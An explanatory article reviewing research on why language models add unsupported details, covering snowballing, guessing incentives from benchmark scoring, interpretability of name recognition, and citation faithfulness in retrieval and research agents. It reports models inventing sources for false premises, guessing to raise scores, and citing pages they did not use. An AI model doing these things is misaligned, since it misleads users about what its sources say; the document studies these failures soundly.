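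This matters most when the premise comes from a source other than the user, such as a retrieved page or another AI agent, because the user may never learn that the answer depends on it. A user who writes "given that each costs $3" chose that price and will remember it.

Madiraju also compared asking about a missing fact with asserting it. On the maths problems, all three models he tested flagged the missing fact less often when he asserted it. On the reading passages, Gemma-4-E2B's flagging fell from 94.7% to 52.7%, but the two Qwen models flagged nearly everything either way. The Qwen results count against the effect being general. Madiraju calls them uninformative because both models were near the maximum, but the predicted effect was a fall in flagging, and a rate near 100% has plenty of room to fall.

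### Judges and a prompt that backfired

Madiraju then used the same four models as judges. Given a worked solution, each model had to decide whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a necessary step, and some contained an invented supporting fact.

| Judge | Rejected intact solutions | Rejected solutions with a missing step | Rejected solutions with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
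| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed 78 to 99% of the solutions with a missing step. Madiraju points out that passing them can be defensible, because a reader can sometimes infer the step and the judges only had to decide whether the answer followed. Qwen2.5-3B answered "VALID" to almost everything, so we can learn little about its judgement from its results.

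The largest judge was more lenient towards gaps than towards invented facts, the opposite of what he had predicted. Even so, it passed about 71% of the solutions with an invented fact, so a system that relied on it to catch unsupported additions would miss most of them. Larger models may do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

Madiraju first tried having Gemma-4-E2B label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions correctly labelled REJECT fell from 30% to 5%. This test used one prompt on one very small model, and Madiraju doesn't conclude that such prompts fail in general. The one-line caution that helped GPT-4o with fabricated medical details was less demanding, since it didn't require the model to classify the question first.

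## Why are the additions so plausible?

A language model learns in training what text is likely to come next, so when a source lacks a detail, the model tends to supply a typical one. The detail fits the category, such as rare diseases or sleep supplements, even when it is wrong about the particular disease or supplement.

### How one detail leads to the next

If an answer consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability that a model writes it is a product with one factor per token:

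p(answer | source) = p(t₁ | source) × p(t₂ | source, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | source, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This is a general rule of probability, but a language model really does compute the factors in this order.

Suppose a user supplies the sentence "Disease Y is a rare inherited muscle disorder" and asks for a short description. The sentence gives no prevalence, but the model has already written "Disease Y affects about one in". The probabilities for the next number might look like this. The figures are invented, and the table treats each number as one token, although models often split a number into several tokens.

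| Next number | Probability |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 |
| Anything else | 0.07 |

A doctor would find any of the listed numbers believable. "One in 20" has almost no probability because hardly anyone describes a rare disease that way. If these probabilities are accurate for rare muscle diseases in general, "50,000" is the best guess but will be right only about 30% of the time.

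After "affects about one in", the sentence needs a number, so the table has no row for "the source doesn't say". Before starting that phrase, the model could have written "No prevalence figure is available" or left prevalence out. Statements that a figure is unavailable are probably rare in training data, since authors who lack a figure tend to omit the subject without saying so.

Suppose the answer then gives the number of Americans with the disease. The United States has roughly 340 million people, so one in 50,000 gives 6,800 and one in 100,000 gives 3,400. Once "50,000" is in the text, a competent model will give about 6,800 a high probability, say 0.8. The pair then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.8, or 0.24. If the model chose the second figure independently, from the same spread of prevalences, the two figures would match only about 21% of the time overall.

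A reader who checks the two figures against each other will probably find that they agree, which looks like confirmation even though the model derived the second from the first. Less precise details fit in the same way. It is easy to believe that a disease affecting one in 50,000 people takes years to diagnose and has only a handful of specialist clinics, and the model can add both details without any evidence about disease Y.

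Removing the randomness wouldn't solve this. At a temperature of 0, the software would pick "50,000" every time, so the answer would be more consistent but no better supported. In Omar and colleagues' medical cases, setting the temperature to 0 didn't significantly change how often models elaborated on fabricated details.

### Snowballing

The same dependence on earlier tokens can lead a model to invent evidence for its own mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

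- Is this number prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (The answer was always no.)
- Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? (The answer was always no.)

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested models on problems expected to take several steps of work, more than a model can do before its first token. GPT-4 still opened with "Yes" or "No" on 95.7% of the questions, and ChatGPT on 98.4%. The explanation that followed had to fit that opening. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 isn't prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685.

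The researchers then opened a new session and asked the same model about each false claim separately. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who went to the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately whether he had studied there, it answered no and correctly gave his college as Bowdoin. The researchers call this "snowballing", because an early error leads to further errors that the model would otherwise avoid.

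The percentages are less informative than they look. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the original questions right, but every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that habitually opened with "No" would fail every question about primes. Conversely, a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score on the check for false claims. The Hale example is better evidence because GPT-4 supplied the correct college.

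When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. This fits the idea that answering too early causes the errors. But the extra steps also let the model do more computation before it answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

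Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they should be less likely to commit to an answer with their first word. They can still build on a mistake within the reasoning. In a cleaner causal test of this, Madiraju (2026) changed one number in worked maths solutions and left the rest alone. A small Gemma model usually recovered when the number was missing but not when it was wrong.

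*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces snowballing to associations between sequences of words. In its example, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John", whether or not he belongs in the answer. The supplement answer could have grown in the same way. "Supplement" and "sleep" make "melatonin" more likely, which in turn makes a remark about older adults more likely. Similarly, when the patient Henry explained his four children by saying that they were adopted, he gave a second false statement that made sense of the first.

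A false statement in the prompt can have a similar effect if developers train a model to accept it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained models to treat statements in a marked part of the prompt as prior knowledge. When those statements were false, the models invented sources to support them and dismissed the true account. One false statement was that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978. When the user pointed to records of an office in Albuquerque in 1975, the model replied that the office was only "an early operational location" and that founding documents confirmed 1978. Given a made-up economics theorem, the same model added that a 1931 central-banking handbook had codified it.

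This evidence consists of example transcripts, so it doesn't show how often the models did this. Some of the training documents also added supporting detail to false statements, so the models may have learned the habit from training that an ordinary chatbot hasn't had.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Snowballing explains why later details fit earlier ones, but not where the first wrong detail comes from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would make such errors even if its training data contained none. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In one of their examples, three chatbots described Adam Kalai's own doctoral thesis without searching the web.

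| | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| The real thesis | *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

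Each invented title would suit a thesis in Kalai's field. The models had evidently learned what titles such theses tend to have without learning the title of Kalai's.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur across a huge number of texts, so a model can learn them well. Birthdays are arbitrary, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model guess the next. A sentence with an invented birthday can therefore have the right grammar, style and format, with only the date wrong.

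To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a classification task. Take a mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen errors, half of each, and ask which are valid. A language model can do this because it gives every statement a probability. If E is the set of possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that:

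error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of errors. The term δ measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

If a model has no way to learn a fact, it can tell the true version from false ones little better than chance, so its classification error rate is close to one half, and twice that is close to 1. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right date, so the second term is tiny. A well-calibrated model that states such a birthday will therefore nearly always be wrong.

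Another theorem estimates how many facts of this kind there are. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many the data missed altogether, not because models forget whatever they have seen only once. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%.

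The theorem is also weaker than the slogan. One of the corrections it subtracts is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is about 12 percentage points with a million examples, which removes more than half of a 20% bound, and about 1.5 points with a hundred million.

These results cover base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained further to become chatbots. Even these models don't have to make errors. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make none, and neither would a small database of correct answers that abstained on every other question. Both avoid errors by having a large δ. Other researchers have tried to prove that hallucination is inevitable for any language model, using functions that no computer can compute. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) questions whether such proofs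 have any practical implications.

Another objection concerns the definition of an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no separate concept of truth. It defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the distribution the training texts come from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by leaving the set of errors open. An evaluator can define it by truth or by support, but the theorem doesn't determine which definition to use.

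The theory also fits invented figures better than invented mechanisms. The prevalence of disease Y could be almost any number within a plausible range, whereas melatonin is a reasonable guess at how a sleep supplement works. The model's mistake is to state that guess as a fact about supplement X.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think that guessing survives because most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and abstaining earns 0, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

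p − (1 − p) × L

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess that is 10% likely to be right scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
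| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Guessing raises the average score when p, the chance of being right, is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 3, guessing is therefore worthwhile only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3.) For disease Y, the guess of 50,000 would earn 0.3 points on average with no penalty and lose 1.8 with a penalty of 3.

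Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when the documents it finds aren't enough to answer the question.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, the model that invents more.

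The 2026 paper then tests whether scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, then checked whether their two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. When the prompts stated the score for abstaining and the scoring followed that rule, the safeguard improved every model's score.

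Without the safeguard, all four models were overconfident even though the prompt told them the penalty for errors. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but when it was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, each model would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and the experiment shows that a developer who selects for accuracy could reject a method that prevents errors. Neither shows that leaderboards made today's models guess. That conclusion rests on a reasonable inference about how companies choose their data and training methods.

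Training experiments give more direct evidence that rewards matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" during training shifts the balance between correct answers and errors. But the main tests used mathematics questions, and they don't show which rewards shaped any commercial chatbot.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account and attributes hallucination to the architecture. A model must produce some sequence of tokens, and "it has no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding". The paper argues that better tests could teach a model to write "I don't know" in certain contexts, but that the phrase would be one more learned pattern. That point is fair. But if a model had no internal sign of whether it had learned the answer, rewards could make it abstain more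 often without making it abstain on the right questions. Researchers can look inside a model to investigate whether such a sign exists.

The incentive account has another gap that matters more for unsupported additions. It concerns questions with one right answer, where a model that doesn't guess gives no answer. A model asked for a summary can leave out a percentage and still do the task, and a test of accuracy gives no extra credit for including one.

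Models may add details because graders prefer fuller answers. In the only one of the ten benchmarks that wasn't graded strictly right or wrong, Kalai and colleagues found that the scoring guide might rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. That hints at a reward for extra detail, but the SimpleQA experiment doesn't test it.

### How a model recognises names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal inside language models that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the main analysis on Llama 3.1 8B.

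At every token, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then looked for features that were active for one group and almost never for the other. The best ones worked across all four subjects. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and for "Turquoise Submarine".

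A feature that accompanies unfamiliar names need not affect what the model writes, so the researchers changed the features directly. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model:

- Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every time.
- Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often.
- Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model had declined to answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but after the change it invented an answer.

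For comparison, the researchers strengthened randomly chosen features by the same amount. The experiments show that the features being tested can cause or prevent a refusal, which is evidence against the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that models lack any such mechanism. But the changes were large, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. The experiments also don't show how much of a model's ordinary invention comes from a feature that is wrongly active or inactive.

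Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of how recognizing a name affects the model's answer. Attention heads are parts of the network that move information between tokens, and some of them carry facts from a name to the point where the model is about to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was famous.

Both the "known" and "unknown" features came from the base model, before chat training. This suggests that training a chatbot to decline uses a signal that pretraining already produced. The chatbot doesn't always use that signal well. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes".

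A model can also recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about the thing named. Its training data may contain a good deal about a rare disease but no reliable prevalence figure. The model would then recognise the disease's name, nothing would prompt a refusal, and it could complete "one in" with a typical number. This is an inference from how the features work, and the experiments didn't test it, but it would explain why models invent details about real things as well as imaginary ones.

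The researchers looked for a signal closer to the answer and found a feature that was more active before wrong answers. In other text, it responded to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". In an older Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, it was more active before a wrong answer than before a correct one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This gives some warning of an error, but not enough to decide when the model should abstain.

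### Copying from the source and recalling from training

Recognition matters most when the prompt gives the model only a name. When the prompt includes a document, the model can copy from it or draw on information stored in its weights. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure these two processes separately in Llama models. They did most of the analysis on Llama 2 7B, using the human-labelled answers in RAGTruth.

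The researchers used the model's attention heads to measure how much it drew on the document. For each new token, they took the 10% of the document's tokens that a head attended to most and compared the model's internal representation of those tokens with that of the new one. A high similarity suggests that the document shaped the answer.

They measured how much the model recalled from its weights by looking at its feed-forward layers, which previous research had identified as the main store of learned knowledge. They converted the model's internal state into next-token probabilities just before and just after each of these layers, then compared the two to see how much the layer changed the prediction.

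Answers with hallucinations scored lower on use of the document in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and higher on recall, especially in the later layers. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be those that copy tokens, although the correlations were moderate, at 0.41 and 0.46. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right passage but that the model lost the information afterwards.

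These comparisons are correlational. RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summaries and descriptions of data, so part of the difference could come from the task if one kind of task produces more hallucinations.

Sun and colleagues therefore added noise to the copying heads' attention and, separately, amplified the feed-forward layers most strongly linked to hallucination. Each change affected the probability that the model gave to truthful answers much more than the same change to other heads or layers did.

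This shows that these parts affect whether the model can reproduce a truthful answer. It is weaker evidence about invention, because a lower probability for the truthful answer doesn't show what the model would write instead. With noise added to its copying heads, the model might invent a mechanism or write nonsense.

In another intervention, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers while the model was writing, whenever the two scores indicated a likely hallucination. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful "to a certain extent". Because this intervention changes the output itself, it is better causal evidence that the balance between copying and recall matters, though the result depends on GPT-4o's judgement.

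The scores can also be used to detect hallucinations, though they are only modestly better than existing methods. On RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B, the best version ranked a hallucinated answer above a truthful one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing method. On a second dataset, the figures were 79% and 71%. Some of the errors must therefore involve more than too much recall and too little copying.

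Neither score measures whether an addition is true. A model draws on its weights both when it adds the correct "2016" to the mayoral summary and when it renames Goldsmith "Nigel". Weakening recall would tend to suppress both kinds of addition. That would suit someone who wants a strictly faithful summary, but someone who wants a doctor's working diagnosis in a clinical note would lose some of the inferences that make the note useful.

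## Do citations show where a claim came from?

A citation gives the reader a page to check, but it doesn't show that the model took the statement from that page. A model can produce a fact from its training and then cite a retrieved page that happens to support it.

### Support and use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model retrieves two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first.

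If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, the citation passes a test of citation support. It may still fail a test of citation faithfulness, which requires that the model actually used the document. Almost any model can name Germany's capital without reading anything, and its answer and citation would look the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call answering from memory and then finding a document to match "post-rationalization". A model that did this carelessly might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would fail both tests.

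Someone who only wants to know a country's capital needs a source that supports the answer, even if the model didn't use that source to produce it. Whether the model used the source matters more when the user relies on the model to report what a document contains. Suppose a hospital changes a dose in its guidelines. A model that answers from memory and cites the guidelines will seem reliable until the change, then give the old dose with a link to the new document. A reader who opens the link will notice the error, but citations can also make people trust an answer without checking it.

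In some systems, the model writes the whole answer first and software then searches for pages to cite. Those citations can't show where the claims came from, because the model did not have the pages when it wrote the answer.

### Citation recall and precision

The standard measures of citation quality check only whether citations support the statements they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

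| Sentence | Pages cited | Cited pages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Four of 30 patients who took X said they slept better." | Trial report | Trial report |
| "Melatonin is a hormone that rises in the evening." | Encyclopedia, hospital website | Both |
| "X raises evening melatonin." | Encyclopedia | None |
| "Evening melatonin is low in one in three adults over 60." | None | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 75%. If the model deleted the citation from the melatonin mechanism, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% and the invented mechanism would still be in the answer.

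A model can also raise its precision by adding unnecessary citations. In another of Wallat and colleagues' examples, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer gives five citations for the book's title and the fact that it is a novel, but none for "three months", the detail the user asked for.

These measures grew out of work in the early 2020s. Rashkin and colleagues developed a way to measure whether an identified source supports a generated statement. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined whether this holds for search engines that write their own answers, and Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark in which models must cite passages sentence by sentence.

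### Citations in long research reports

A research agent is a system in which a language model searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write such reports. Software paired each sentence with the page it cited and checked whether the link opened. A judge model then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows eight of the models, some of which their developers have since replaced.

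| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page backs the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

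The paper calls the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited source supports a statement, so a true statement can fail too. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial research agents, describes a false claim and a true claim that their citations didn't support. One report claimed that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but it cited the government's page on the case, where the timetable gives 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but linked to a page that the researchers couldn't find, even in a web archive.

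Some of Onweller and colleagues' choices probably made the support scores too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not it was meant to cover them. The relevance judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. If the same limit applied to the fact check, a statement would have failed whenever its support came further down the page. The number of questions is also uncertain. The paper reports 130, but some of its success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions and would fit 30.

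Other studies report quite different levels of citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The choice of checker could explain much of such a gap. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran several automatic checkers on the same answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers mostly agreed about which citations were fine but disagreed about which to flag.

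Comparisons within one study are safer because the judge stays the same. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, each of two models could make before writing. The table gives the share of citations where the cited page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
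| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would have noticed no decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which the model mixes up facts as it reads more pages. But more than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, which isn't much reading. Longer searches may also produce reports with more specific claims, and a page on the right topic is less likely to contain an exact date than a general statement. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

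### Where research agents go wrong

Many research agents divide the work among several models. Searchers summarise web pages or extract passages from them, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked each stage of three open-source systems against the material that stage had received. They distinguished four mistakes:

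- The stage adds something that its input doesn't support.
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It uses cited input but leaves out the citation.
- It includes some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

Citation recall for the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The table shows where AI-Q's errors came from.

| Stage of AI-Q | Output with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
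|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracted passages | 3.8% | None |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but far fewer of the final errors were traced to it. One reason is that many of its notes never reached the report. Another is that the tracing method starts from the final report, works backwards and stops at the first stage with a mistake. If the researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would count only the orchestrator's mistake. The 84.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much results would improve if only the orchestrator became perfect.

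About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were in citations for statements that the notes did support. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, made worse errors. About 95% of the errors in its reports were unsupported additions, and the orchestrator often cited sources for precise statistics it had invented. Some of MS-Agent's low recall occurred because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages.

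An addition can also enter early and look well supported later. Hirsch and colleagues found a case in which a searcher invented a claim and the researcher and orchestrator both repeated it accurately, so checking the report against the notes would not have revealed the error.

To test their diagnosis, the researchers gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracted passages instead of the researcher agent's notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be much smaller. The judge model that classified the errors agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

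### Testing for post-rationalisation

Recall and precision can't detect post-rationalisation, because the cited page does support the statement. To detect it, researchers have to change the documents and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to a different document without any factual context, and asked the same question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures cover only the 63 to 70% of cases in which the model repeated its original statement.

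The paper summarises this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which goes beyond what the experiment showed. The 57% is how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The study also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary,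 although the Ledger article was still available.

They calculated the effect of planting as:

effect = P(cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(cites it | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. The second term is then zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The software always picked the most probable token, so the model would repeat its original answer.

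The control mattered more when the answer already cited the passage elsewhere. With nothing planted, the rate of any citation to the passage was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited. Without that comparison, the rate of 79 to 90% with planted words would look alarming.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, software rewards the model when its final answer matches a known correct one. The table shows the effect of planting in the main version of the test.

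| Source of questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training produced no measurable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. This makes sense because the main reward depended on the final answer, and an agent was not penalized for citing the wrong passage.

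The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. On RAGTruth, the base rate was 2.9%, so an improvement that large was impossible. Khan and Bhuyan also disabled the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but the agents weren't working as they had been trained to. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions.

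Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. A more cautious reading is that four planted words could move about one citation in seven. In the Batman case, the model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article both times and then chosen the citation by matching words, in which case the original citation was faithful. Another possibility, which Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, is that the model was following its instructions, since the cartoon passage now contained words from the answer.

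*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests more directly where the answer came from. The researchers change the answer itself throughout the passages, for example from "Berlin" to "Munich", and ask again. A model that now answers "Munich" used the passages, and one that still answers "Berlin" relied on memory. They discard cases where the model gives both answers or neither.

Even this test can give an ambiguous result. A model that reads "Munich" might still answer "Berlin" because its memory overrode the passage. With the original text, the same model might have drawn on both the passage and its memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers therefore need to look inside the model. The paper uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run, to find the components that affect citing.

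### Tracing a statement to the context

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a model's statement to sentences in the supplied text (the context) without asking the model to cite anything. It removes sentences from the context and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement.

Removing every sentence in turn would be slow for a long document, so ContextCite removes random sets of sentences. In one example, 32 such trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In each trial, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent. If p is the probability of the statement, the method fits a simple formula to the results:

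log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weight wᵢ is the score for sentence i. If a statement has a probability of 0.90 when a sentence is present and 0.10 when it is absent, that sentence's score is about 4.4. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.2. The fitting procedure pushes small weights towards zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

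When asked about Germany, a model that knows the capital would probably answer "Berlin" with or without the document, so the document's score would be close to zero. This would show that the model didn't need the document, but not quite that it ignored it, since a person who reads a familiar fact in a book may rely on both the book and memory.

A high score also doesn't show that a sentence supports the claim. If a model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score because it caused the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to check Llama 3 8B's answers. They showed the model only the highest-scoring sentences for each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model was better at judging its answers this way than when it had the whole context.

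The calculation keeps the question and the earlier part of the answer fixed. If a model invents a prevalence and then derives a number of patients from it, that number may get no score from any sentence in the context, because the model based it on its own previous sentence.

### Tracing a statement to the training data

When a statement came from training, researchers can search the training data if the developer has published it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

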